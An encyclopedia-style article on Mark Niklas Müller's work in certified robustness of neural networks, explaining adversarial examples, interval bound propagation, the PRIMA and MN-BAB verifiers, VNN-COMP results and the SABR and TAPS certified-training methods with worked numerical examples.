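# Mark Niklas Müller on certified training and formal verification of neural networks

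## Who Müller is and what it means to certify a neural network

Mark Niklas Müller is a computer scientist who works on mathematical proofs that a trained neural network gives the right answer on every input in some set, including inputs that nobody has tried. He did most of this work at ETH Zurich, in the Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems (SRI) Lab, where Martin Vechev supervised his doctorate. He wrote almost all of his papers with co-authors. This joint work includes PRIMA and MN-BAB, two programs that try to prove a trained network robust, and SABR, a way of training networks so that such proofs succeed.

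He came to the subject from aerospace engineering. According to his SRI Lab profile, he earned a bachelor's degree (2014 to 2018) and a master's degree (2018 to 2020) from the University of Stuttgart, winning a prize for the best overall degree at both levels. The profile also lists a year as an aerodynamicist with the Mercedes Formula One team and a stint at Porsche. He was a doctoral student at the SRI Lab from January 2021 to April 2024 and stayed on as a postdoc. He also co-organised the 2022 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. He then co-founded LogicStar AI, which builds software agents that fix bugs. The launch announcement from INSAIT, a research institute that partners with ETH Zurich, lists him as chief technology officer and Vechev as adviser.

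### Adversarial examples and robustness

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values, computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a barely visible change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. They searched for the change that maximised the network's error, and the same change could also fool a second network trained on different images. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples.

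In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the output of GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier at the time, by shifting pixel values by only 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image. They explain that many small changes can add up to a large one. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. An attacker who can change each input by up to ε shifts this sum most by matching the sign of each change to the sign of its weight. The total shift is then ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 100,000 inputs and weights of average size 0.01, changes of 0.007 shift the sum by 7.

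With ε = 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of attacked images of handwritten digits. Training on both clean and attacked images reduced the error rate to 17.9%. A decade of further work on defences has not removed the weakness, and theorists are still trying to explain it, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

To prove anything, one needs an exact statement of what the network should do. Take an input x whose correct class is t, and fix a perturbation radius ε, the largest change allowed to each input value. The allowed inputs x′ form a box around x. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, call a classifier h robust on this box if

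arg max_j h(x′)_j = t for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

In words, class t gets the highest score everywhere in the box. Their definition also covers regions of other shapes, such as round balls. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. The network is robust at x exactly when the smallest margin in the box is positive, so proving robustness means proving a positive lower bound on the margin throughout the box.

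Robustness in this sense is defined for one input at a time. To evaluate a whole network, researchers report two percentages over a test set. Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs for which researchers have proved that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation.

### Failing to find an attack is not a proof

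The obvious way to test robustness is to attack the network. A successful attack proves that the network is not robust at that input, but we can conclude very little from a failed one. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, and with ε = 2/255 each can take about five settings. That makes roughly 10^2147 allowed images, too many for any test to sample a meaningful fraction of them.

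Random sampling is also a bad way to look for the worst case, since random changes mostly cancel out. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on randomly perturbed digits, the networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of deliberately attacked digits.

Better attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which the network's loss (its measure of error) rises fastest. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the standard case for trusting one of these attacks, projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts somewhere in the box, takes a small step that raises the loss, moves back into the box if it has left it, and repeats. The researchers ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack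 would do much better.

That is decent evidence, but they conceded that isolated worse points could exist and that one can never be sure an attack has found the worst example. By 2022 Müller and colleagues could point to stronger attacks that sometimes broke networks trained against PGD. The 46% accuracy under attack that Mądry and colleagues report on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, is therefore an upper estimate of the network's robustness. Certified accuracy is a lower estimate, because it leaves out robust inputs that nobody managed to prove robust.

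### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. It receives the trained network, a set of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. A verifier is sound if it never proves a false property, which is why its certificates can be trusted. It is complete if it can prove every true property, given enough time. Completeness is desirable but requires a lot of computation, and an incomplete verifier will sometimes stop without an answer on a network that is robust.

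Completeness is possible for networks built from ReLUs, neurons that apply the function max(0, x). *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gave a sound and complete method. It is complete because each ReLU has only two cases: a negative input becomes 0, and a positive input passes through unchanged. Once the case is fixed for every ReLU, the network is a linear function, which the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear constraints, can handle exactly. However, n ReLUs can have up to 2^n combinations of cases. Katz and colleagues worked on 45 prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance with 300 ReLUs each, so the worst case was about 10^90 combinations. In practice, Reluplex could avoid splitting most ReLUs into cases, and it proved several properties, for instance that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

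Even a cleverer algorithm almost certainly cannot avoid the exponential worst case, because Katz and colleagues showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. They did this by translating the problem 3-SAT into a verification problem. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or not-B or C". A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in general, and a fast method for any NP-complete problem would give fast methods for all of them.

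*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a more recent translation, using a network with one input per variable and four ReLUs per clause. Three of the ReLUs contribute 1/3 for each true term in the clause, and the fourth subtracts the surplus, so a clause adds exactly 1/3 if at least one of its terms is true and nothing otherwise. Inputs strictly between 0 and 1 never give a larger output than the best true-or-false choice. For m clauses, the largest possible output is therefore (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any choice leaves unsatisfied. Proving that the output always stays below m/3 is the same task as proving that no choice satisfies every clause.

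Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Proving that every input is safe is the complementary problem, which is coNP-complete. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) identifies this proof problem as the task of complete verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN.

Verification remains hard even when the network's architecture is heavily restricted. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proved this for networks with a single layer, and Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved it in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* for deep networks only four neurons wide with a single number as input. The hard cases do not all depend on finely tuned weights either. Soltanalian's main theorem shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial expected time for every starting network, even after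 small random noise is added to every weight. These results do not mean that the networks people actually train are hard to verify, as Soltanalian states explicitly.

Most large-scale work therefore gives up completeness. In *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) describe state-of-the-art verifiers as incomplete in general and report that their underlying methods scale to networks with millions of neurons. These methods track a simpler region that contains every output the network can produce. If the whole region is safe, so is the network. The network may also be safe when part of the region is not, because it may never produce the outputs in that part.

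### Interval bound propagation

The simplest method of this kind is interval bound propagation (IBP), also called the Box relaxation. It passes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron through the network, layer by layer. At the input, the box has centre x and radius δ = ε in every coordinate. Two rules do the rest:

- **Linear layer.** If the layer computes Wx + b and its input box has centre x and radius δ, the output box has centre Wx + b and radius |W|δ, where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value.
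- **ReLU.** Apply max(0, ·) to the lower bound and to the upper bound. The results are the new bounds.

The radius |W|δ is the same sum of absolute weights that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain why attacks work. For a neuron fed directly by the inputs, this radius is exact because some allowed input pushes every term in the same direction. IBP takes only about twice the arithmetic of running the network once. It is sound because the intervals at every step contain every value the neurons can take.

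It is far from complete, and a network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show it. Let the margin be

m = 0.4 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), with x anywhere in [−1, 1].

| Quantity | True range | IBP interval |
|---|---|---|
| x | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| x − 0.5 | [−1.5, 0.5] | [−1.5, 0.5] |
| ReLU(x) | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| ReLU(x − 0.5) | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] |
| m | [0.4, 0.9] | [−0.1, 1.4] |

For x below 0, both ReLUs output 0 and the margin is 0.4. Between 0 and 0.5, only the first is active, and the margin rises from 0.4 to 0.9. Beyond 0.5, both outputs grow at the same rate, so their difference stays at 0.5 and the margin stays at 0.9. The true minimum is therefore 0.4, and the network is robust. The IBP lower bound is 0.4 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.1, which is negative and so can't prove robustness.

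Every interval in the table is exact until the last row, where IBP combines the two ReLUs without tracking that both depend on the same x. Its lower bound pairs ReLU(x) = 0, which requires x ≤ 0, with ReLU(x − 0.5) = 0.5, which requires x = 1, so no input can produce both values.

Müller and colleagues illustrate the same failure with a small two-input network, where the true margin never falls below 0.3 but the Box bound is −0.6. In deeper networks the errors compound because each layer starts from a box that is already too large.

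### Training for the worst case

Verification takes the network as given. The other option is to train a network that is robust in the first place, and for this Mądry and colleagues popularised a min-max objective. Ordinary training picks the weights θ that minimise the average loss L on the training data. Robust training minimises the average of the worst loss in each box:

min over θ of E[ max over allowed x′ of L(h_θ(x′), t) ].

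Computing the inner maximum is as hard as verification, so training has to use an estimate, either from below or from above.

Adversarial training estimates the worst-case loss from below. It runs an attack such as PGD on each training input and updates the weights on the bad input the attack finds. That input is in the box, so its loss cannot exceed the true maximum, but it may be much lower. For the small network above, which has two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), so the true worst loss is about 0.51, at m = 0.4. But the margin is flat for x above 0.5, so the gradient there is zero and an attack that starts there never moves. It returns m = 0.9 and a loss of about 0.34. This happens for a quarter of all random starting points in [−1, 1].

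Certified training minimises an upper bound on the maximum loss. It computes this bound from bounds on the margin, which it can obtain with IBP, for example. Here the margin bound of −0.1 gives a loss of about 0.74, higher than any real input can cause. Reducing this loss makes the network easier to verify, but some of the training effort goes into guarding against inputs that do not exist.

Both errors affect the trained networks. Adversarially trained networks tend to hold up well under attack, but Singh and colleagues (2025) found that in most cases nobody can prove them safe. Networks trained with IBP are much easier to prove robust, but Müller and colleagues describe their standard accuracy as severely reduced.

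## PRIMA and MN-BAB: proving that a trained network is robust

IBP failed on the small example network because it treated the two ReLU outputs as unrelated, although both depend on the same x. Müller's two verifiers, PRIMA and MN-BAB, track such dependencies without working through every combination of ReLU cases. Both build on a tighter description of a single ReLU.

### The triangle relaxation

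Suppose a ReLU's input x lies between l and u. If the whole range is on one side of 0, the ReLU is linear there and a verifier can treat it exactly. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable and its graph has a kink. Verifiers then use a convex relaxation, a simpler convex region that contains every value the ReLU can produce, and usually more. (A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) For a single ReLU y = max(0, x), the smallest such region is a triangle:

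y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The triangle bounds y in terms of x, which an interval does not. In the earlier example, the margin is m = 0.4 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) with x in [−1, 1]. If y₁ and y₂ are the two ReLU outputs, the triangles give y₁ ≥ max(0, x) and y₂ ≤ 0.25(x + 1). The margin is therefore at least 0.4 + max(0, x) − 0.25(x + 1), which is smallest at x = 0, where it equals 0.15. This proves robustness, whereas IBP's bound of −0.1 did not. But the bound is still loose, since the true minimum is 0.4. If the constant in the network were 0.2 instead of 0.4, the network would still be robust, but the triangles, like IBP, would fail to prove it.

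The loss of precision comes from treating the neurons separately. At x = 0, the triangles allow y₁ = 0 together with y₂ = 0.25, although y₂ can never exceed y₁ in this network. Each triangle is already as small as it can be, so only a constraint that involves both outputs can help. Adding y₂ ≤ y₁ gives the exact answer, 0.4. Researchers call this limit on neuron-by-neuron precision the single-neuron convex barrier. It matters most in deep networks, where the errors can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

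### PRIMA

Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), in *PRIMA*, found a fast way to compute such joint constraints. Ideally a verifier would use the convex hull of a whole layer, meaning the smallest convex region that contains all its possible inputs and outputs. The cost of computing it is exponential in the number of neurons, so PRIMA works on small groups:

1. It divides a layer's unstable neurons into sets and picks overlapping groups from each set, typically of three to five neurons. The experiments all used groups of three.
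2. It encloses each group's possible inputs in an octahedron, a region whose faces limit single inputs and their sums and differences. A group of k neurons gets 3^k − 1 of these limits, so 26 for three neurons. The exact region would be too expensive to compute.
3. It cuts the octahedron wherever one of the inputs is 0. In each of the resulting pieces every ReLU is linear, with either y = 0 or y = x. PRIMA adds the outputs one at a time, sets each to its exact value in each piece, and joins neighbouring pieces before it adds the next. This is the split-bound-lift method.
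4. Each join requires a convex hull, which PRIMA approximates from outside.
5. It collects the constraints from all groups and passes them to a linear programming solver, which searches for the smallest margin they allow.

Müller and colleagues work through an example with two ReLU neurons whose inputs satisfy |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 2 and x₂ ≤ 1.2. PRIMA finds the joint constraint y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 on their outputs, which follows from the first inequality because ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2. Over this input region, the joint constraint limits y₁ + y₂ to 2, which is its true maximum, while the triangle relaxations of the individual neurons allow 2.75.

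The approximate hull is PRIMA's main technical invention. A polyhedron can be described by its corners or by its faces, and converting between the two is slow. PRIMA moves to a dual space in which corners and faces swap roles and joining two regions becomes intersecting them. There it keeps every face of the intersection but only some of the corners. A region with missing corners is too small, but duality reverses inclusion, so the result is too large once PRIMA translates it back, which keeps the verifier sound. The method is exact in up to three dimensions, which is why it helps to add the outputs one at a time. For groups of four ReLUs, computing a standard exact hull took several minutes per group, while PRIMA's method took less than 50 milliseconds.

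In the first preprint, PRIMA verified up to 14, 30 and 34 percentage points more of the tested images than earlier verifiers on ReLU, Sigmoid and Tanh networks (the last two use smooth S-shaped functions in place of ReLUs). The version published at the POPL conference in 2022 raised the ReLU figure to 20 points. On a nine-layer Tanh network, for example, PRIMA verified 52 of 100 images, while the earlier method DeepPoly verified 18.

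PRIMA still left many cases unproved. On a normally trained ReLU network with only 510 neurons, it verified 510 of 1,000 handwritten digits, compared with 441 for the best earlier verifier. Judging by attacks, as many as 842 could have been robust.

They also applied PRIMA to DAVE, an NVIDIA driving network with 107,032 neurons. DAVE predicts a steering angle from a camera image, so PRIMA bounds the angle instead of proving a class. For ε = 2/255, the certified range of angles was 16.5° wide on average, compared with 19.6° for the simpler verifier GPUPoly. At half that radius, PRIMA reduced the certified average error only from 10.35° to 10.17°, while increasing the time per image from under 2 seconds to 130 seconds. PRIMA could handle a network of this size, but a 16.5° range is a weak guarantee for steering a car.

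### Branch and bound

PRIMA is incomplete, so if its lower bound is negative and no attack succeeds, it remains unknown whether the network is robust. Branch and bound then splits the problem into cases and bounds each one, splitting further where necessary, until it has proved every case or found a counterexample.

The example network needs only one split, at x = 0.5, where the second ReLU switches on. For x between −1 and 0.5, y₂ is 0 and y₁ is at least 0, so the margin is at least 0.4. For x between 0.5 and 1, y₁ is at least 0.5 and y₂ is at most 0.5, so the margin is again at least 0.4. The two cases cover every allowed input, and even IBP is precise enough to prove the bound in each.

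Large networks are harder to verify because every split can double the number of cases, and fixing one ReLU among thousands barely improves the bound. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) introduces MN-BAB, which uses PRIMA's constraints inside branch and bound. Each case then starts from a tighter bound, so fewer splits are necessary.

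PRIMA's linear programming solver ran on ordinary processors and was too slow to call for every case. MN-BAB uses Lagrange multipliers instead, which suit graphics processors. Suppose we want the minimum of f under a constraint g ≤ 0. For any number γ ≥ 0, the sum f + γg is no larger than f wherever the constraint holds, so the minimum of f + γg is a valid lower bound. In the example, f is the margin 0.4 + y₁ − y₂ and the joint constraint is y₂ − y₁ ≤ 0. The sum is

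0.4 + (1 − γ)(y₁ − y₂).

With γ = 0, the best single-neuron bound is 0.15, as before. The bound rises steadily as γ increases. At γ = 1, the two ReLUs cancel and the bound reaches 0.4 without any split.

In a real network, MN-BAB starts from the margin and works backwards, replacing each layer's outputs with linear bounds in terms of the layer before. At each ReLU layer, it adds the joint constraints with multipliers γ and the constraints from earlier splits with multipliers β, and chooses a slope α between 0 and 1 for the lower bound of each unstable ReLU. This leaves a linear function a·x + c of the input. Its minimum over a box with centre x₀ and radius ε is a·x₀ + c minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of a's entries, the same sum that governs the attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. Gradient ascent then improves α, β and γ. Every permitted choice of these values gives a sound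 bound, so MN-BAB can stop as soon as the bound is positive.

MN-BAB is complete for ReLU networks for the same reason Reluplex is. Once it has split every unstable ReLU, the network is linear in each remaining case, and the bound is exact with the best β. This argument doesn't hold for Sigmoid and Tanh, because no finite number of splits makes them linear.

The running time depends heavily on which ReLU MN-BAB splits next. It gives priority to neurons whose joint constraints affect the bound most, and less weight to splits that take a lot of computation. On the ResNet6-A network, branch and bound with a standard splitting rule and no joint constraints verified 42 of 100 colour photographs. Adding joint constraints raised this to 47, and the new splitting rules raised it to 55, while the average time fell from 247 to 171 seconds.

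Researchers are still improving this choice. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, choose which neuron to split by looking at the input where the relaxed network breaks the property. In their example, one neuron has input range [−2, 18] and another has [−4, 4]. At the failing input, the relaxation overshoots the wide neuron's true output by 1 and the narrow neuron's by 2, so it is better to split the narrow one. Their rule reduced the number of cases and the running time.

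### How much MN-BAB gained

Ferrari and colleagues compared MN-BAB with ERAN, which combines PRIMA with an exact encoding of some neurons, and with β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier without PRIMA's constraints. The table gives the percentage of images each method verified, with the better of two splitting rules used for MN-BAB. The last column gives an upper bound on the percentage of robust images, obtained by excluding those that were successfully attacked.

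| Network | Images | ERAN | β-CROWN | MN-BAB | At most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvSmall (digits) | 1,000 | 73.2 | 71.6 | 71.0 | 73.2 |
| ConvSuper (digits) | 1,000 | 0.5 | out of memory | 19.2 | 37.3 |
| ConvBig (photographs) | 1,000 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 51.5 | 55.0 |
| ResNet6-A (photographs) | 100 | 45 | 52 | 55 | 75 |
| ResNet8-A (photographs) | 100 | 11 | 18 | 23 | 70 |

On ConvSmall, ERAN determined whether the network was robust for every image, and MN-BAB did slightly worse. The exact encoding works well on small networks, and Ferrari and colleagues concluded that such benchmarks had become too easy to be informative. The encoding doesn't scale to ConvSuper, where MN-BAB raised the share of images verified from almost nothing to 19.2%.

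The preprint reports gains of up to 28%, while ETH Zurich's record of the paper gives 26%. No row of the preprint's results shows a gain of 28 percentage points, but the figure matches the relative increase on ResNet8-A, from 18 to 23 images out of 100. Another 47 images remained undecided on that network.

### What no relaxation can do

A network's designer, unlike a verifier, can choose among the many ReLU networks that compute the same function, and a relaxation can be exact on one and loose on another. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023, published at ICLR 2024), Baader, Müller and colleagues proved that for some functions, no ReLU network makes the triangle relaxation exact. They call an analysis precise if its bounds equal the true range of the output on every input box.

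For piecewise linear functions of a single input, any function that only rises or only falls can be encoded by a network that even IBP analyzes precisely. The triangle relaxation extends this to every convex function, and multi-neuron relaxations extend it to all of these functions.

With two inputs, the triangle relaxation already fails to bound the maximum of x and y exactly. The obvious network for this function is y + ReLU(x − y). When both inputs range over [0, 1], the triangle's upper bound on the ReLU is (x − y + 1)/2. The bound on the whole expression is therefore (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, while the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues show that adding neurons or layers does not help. Every finite network for this function has a small region around some point with x = y where each ReLU either never switches or switches exactly on the line x = y. In that region,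 the triangle relaxation is no tighter on the larger network than on the obvious one. Since the triangle is the tightest single-neuron relaxation, the result holds for every other one too.

The theorem is about exact bounds. Earlier work had shown that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any chosen error, there is a network whose IBP bounds are within that error of the function's exact bounds. IBP may therefore still prove a property that holds with some margin, but training is not guaranteed to find such a network.

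Considering several neurons together does not remove the limit in general. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows that a relaxation can fail even when it uses the exact convex hull of every layer, which is far more than PRIMA can compute. In the paper's example, the first part of a network can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint (1, 1). Any convex region that contains both outputs must also contain the midpoint. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 on every reachable output but 0 at the midpoint, so the relaxation gives a lower bound of 0 or less. The error can be arbitrarily large in other networks, and taking the hull over any fixed number of layers at once does not eliminate it.

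However, Mao and colleagues found two ways to make multi-neuron relaxations exact. One is to rewrite the network with extra ReLUs that leave its function unchanged, which cannot work in general for single-neuron relaxations. The other is to divide the input region into convex pieces, which requires fewer pieces with multi-neuron relaxations than with single-neuron ones. This supports MN-BAB's design, which uses joint constraints to reduce the number of cases and splitting to make verification complete.

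### VNN-COMP and the verifiers of 2026

The results of published comparisons depend on who chose the networks and settings. VNN-COMP, a competition held every year since 2020, runs all tools on cloud machines of equal cost. Müller co-organised it in 2022. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Under the 2026 rules, a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and running out of time earns nothing. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

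One tool, from Huan Zhang's team at the University of Illinois, has dominated the competition, winning for the fourth consecutive year in 2024 (Wyllie, 2024, *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*). The field of entrants has grown from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to thirteen ranked tools in 2026.

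MN-BAB was not among the thirteen entrants. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists the Zhang team's α,β-CROWN first in the main track with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points, ahead of Vibecheck with 2,279, PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. Vibecheck was written in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. α,β-CROWN's design is close to MN-BAB's. It optimises linear bounds on a graphics processor, splits ReLUs, and tightens the relaxation with extra constraints called cutting planes.

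α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, 1,982 of them by proof. For comparison, Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered a deliberately simple tool that tries an attack and then computes linear bounds, first without and then with optimised slopes, but never splits. It proved 544 properties. Part of the difference comes from hardware, since the simple tool ran without a graphics processor.

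The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest was VGG16, an image classifier with 150,528 input values. Some of its tasks, however, allowed changes to only a single pixel. Most of the other image classifiers had between about 60,000 and 7 million parameters, and the vision transformers had fewer than 80,000.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. One new benchmark uses medium-sized networks that researchers had trained to be certifiable. When its creator ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about them, with 1,000 seconds for each, 2,994 timed out, including 14% of those about the worst network.

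Verifiers have bugs, so their soundness also needs testing. One benchmark translates 3-SAT formulas with known answers into networks, and another hides counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss. In the main track, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, one from α,β-CROWN and none from Vibecheck or PyRAT. Their long-term goal is for every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

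## SABR: training a network so that its robustness can be proved

PRIMA and MN-BAB could prove more than earlier verifiers because their relaxations were tighter. In certified training, however, tighter relaxations made the results worse, even though they bound the worst-case loss more closely. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) compared several relaxations by training the same small network with each on handwritten digits (ε = 0.3) and verifying every result with MN-BAB. Certified accuracy was 77.23% with IBP but only 66.69% with DeepPoly, a far tighter relaxation that bounds each neuron by linear functions of the input.

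### Why loose bounds train better

The trouble lies in the shape of the loss. Training follows a gradient, so it works best when a small change in the weights causes a small change in the loss. DeepPoly can violate this even in a network with a single weight w, as Balauca and colleagues show:

y = 1 + ReLU(x + w), with x anywhere in [−1, 1].

For an unstable ReLU, DeepPoly uses either 0 or the ReLU's input as the lower bound, whichever leaves less area between the lower and upper bounds. The choice switches at w = 0. The lower bound on y is 1 for w ≤ 0 but w for small positive w, so it drops from 1 to 0 as w passes 0. At w = 0.1, the gradient points towards a larger w, which raises the bound slowly, although lowering w to 0 would raise it to 1. IBP's lower bound stays at 1 up to w = 1 and then rises continuously.

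But IBP training greatly lowers standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, the best published IBP network classified 66.84% of unmodified images correctly. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) measured 91.27% for an ordinarily trained CNN7, the seven-layer network most papers in this field use.

### Training on a small box

SABR, short for Small Adversarial Bounding Regions, keeps IBP but applies it to a much smaller box. For each training input x with correct class t, Müller and colleagues proceed as follows:

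1. Set the radius of the small box to τ = λε, where λ is a number between 0 and 1.
2. Run a PGD attack in the full allowed region to find an input x* with a high loss.
3. Move x* to the nearest point x′ that differs from x by at most ε − τ in every coordinate. The box of radius τ around x′ then fits inside the allowed region.
4. Pass this small box through the network with IBP. For each wrong class i, this gives an upper bound uᵢ on its score minus the score of class t.
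5. Update the weights to reduce the loss ln(1 + Σ e^(uᵢ)), where the sum runs over all wrong classes.

When λ = 1, the small box is the whole region, so SABR is ordinary IBP training. As λ approaches 0, the box shrinks to a single point and SABR becomes adversarial training.

In the earlier example network, the margin is m = 0.4 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), the centre is 0 and ε = 1. If λ = 0.2 and the attack ends at x = −0.5, the small box is [−0.7, −0.3]. Both ReLUs are 0 everywhere in it, so IBP gives a margin of 0.4, which is the true minimum for the full region. IBP on the full region gave −0.1.

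The attack could also end at x = 0.9. A box around this point would extend past 1, so step 3 moves the centre to 0.8 and the box becomes [0.6, 1]. This box contains none of the worst inputs, so IBP's lower bound, 0.4 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.5, is higher than the true minimum and the training loss is too low.

SABR's loss is therefore not a sound bound for the full region, so a low loss doesn't prove that the network is robust. After training, a verifier such as MN-BAB checks every allowed input to prove robustness. The network may turn out to be less robust than it appeared during training, but the unsound loss can't lead to a false certificate.

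### Why shrinking the box helps so much

Each linear layer multiplies the radius of a box by a fixed factor, which Müller and colleagues measured at between 10 and 100 for most layers. Shrinking the input box to one tenth of its width usually shrinks the output box to less than one tenth of its width, because ReLUs do not multiply the radius by a fixed factor. Their box-growth theorem explains this effect.

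When the interval of possible inputs to one ReLU widens slightly about its centre, the effect on the output depends on where the interval lies. If it lies above 0, the output interval widens by the same amount. If it lies below 0, the output stays at 0. If it straddles 0, only its upper end affects the output, which widens half as fast as the input. As input intervals grow, more of them straddle 0. The rate at which the output widens then falls from full to half for intervals that were above 0, and rises from zero to half for those that were below. If centres below 0 are more common than centres the same distance above it, the increases outweigh the decreases, and the average output width grows more than proportionally to the input width.

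Trained networks tend to be lopsided in this way. On a typical input, 73.8% of ReLUs were inactive in an IBP-trained network and 64.1% in a SABR-trained one. The effect compounds over the layers, and in both networks the measured growth looked roughly exponential in the radius of the input box.

Keeping the output box narrow conflicts with accuracy during training. IBP's bound on the loss depends on the scores at the centre of the box and on how far they could move, so training with a wide box suppresses all movement, including movement the network needs to tell classes apart. Müller and colleagues checked this by comparing the gradient of each robust loss with the gradient of the ordinary loss on unmodified images. The cosine similarity between the two gradients (1 means the same direction) was 0.56 for IBP and 0.81 for SABR with λ = 0.05.

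SABR's networks also remain feasible to verify. 3.67% of their ReLUs were unstable over the full region at ε = 2/255, compared with 1.18% after IBP training and 65.5% after adversarial training. Branch and bound therefore has far fewer cases to consider than in an adversarially trained network.

### SABR's results and its need for a precise verifier

The table shows standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, as Müller and colleagues reported them. They ran SABR themselves and took the other numbers from earlier papers.

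| Method | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84 / 52.85 | 48.94 / 34.97 |
| SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 52.38 / 35.13 |
| SortNet | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 |

At the smaller radius, SABR gained 12 percentage points of standard accuracy and 10 of certified accuracy over IBP. At the larger radius, it gained 3 points of standard accuracy and almost nothing in certified accuracy. SortNet, which was well ahead at the larger radius, uses an architecture in which no output can change by more than the largest change to any input. This design guarantees robustness, but only to one type of perturbation at a time.

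The gains from small boxes depend on the verifier. Müller and colleagues trained networks with λ from 0.0125 to 1 and verified each one with IBP, DeepPoly and MN-BAB. At λ = 1, the three verifiers certified about the same share of images. As λ fell, standard accuracy rose, but the share that IBP could certify dropped quickly, and DeepPoly's share dropped more slowly. Only MN-BAB's share rose, until λ became so small that even MN-BAB failed on many images.

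A later replication shows how large this effect is. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retrained SABR with its published settings for ε = 2/255 and verified the network with CROWN, which is mathematically the same as DeepPoly. They certified 46.29% of images, while Müller and colleagues had certified 62.84% with MN-BAB. Without a verifier as precise as MN-BAB, SABR would have looked worse than plain IBP training at this radius.

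### TAPS: mixing bounds and attacks inside the network

SABR's small box still grows from layer to layer. *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAPS, which stops this growth partway through the network. TAPS passes the full input region through the first part of the network with IBP, then runs an attack on the second part, searching inside the box IBP produced. IBP's overestimate of the worst case and the attack's underestimate then partly cancel.

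Training both parts together is difficult because the attack returns a single point, and a training step for the first part must account for how this point would move if the box changed. Under the obvious rule, a coordinate depends on an edge of the box only if it lies exactly on that edge, which makes most gradients zero and the rest erratic. TAPS instead uses a gradient connector, which makes the dependence full at the edge and reduces it steadily to zero at the middle of the box. An earlier method, COLT, had no such connector and had to train in stages, which took almost two days for a four-layer network.

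On a small network, SABR's average error in estimating the worst-case loss was about a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS reduced it by another factor of five. The gains in certified accuracy were much smaller. At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, TAPS reached 75.09% standard and 61.56% certified accuracy, slightly worse than SABR. STAPS, which combines TAPS with SABR's small boxes, reached 79.76% and 62.98%. STAPS helped more on TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, where it raised certified accuracy from SABR's 20.46% to 22.16%.

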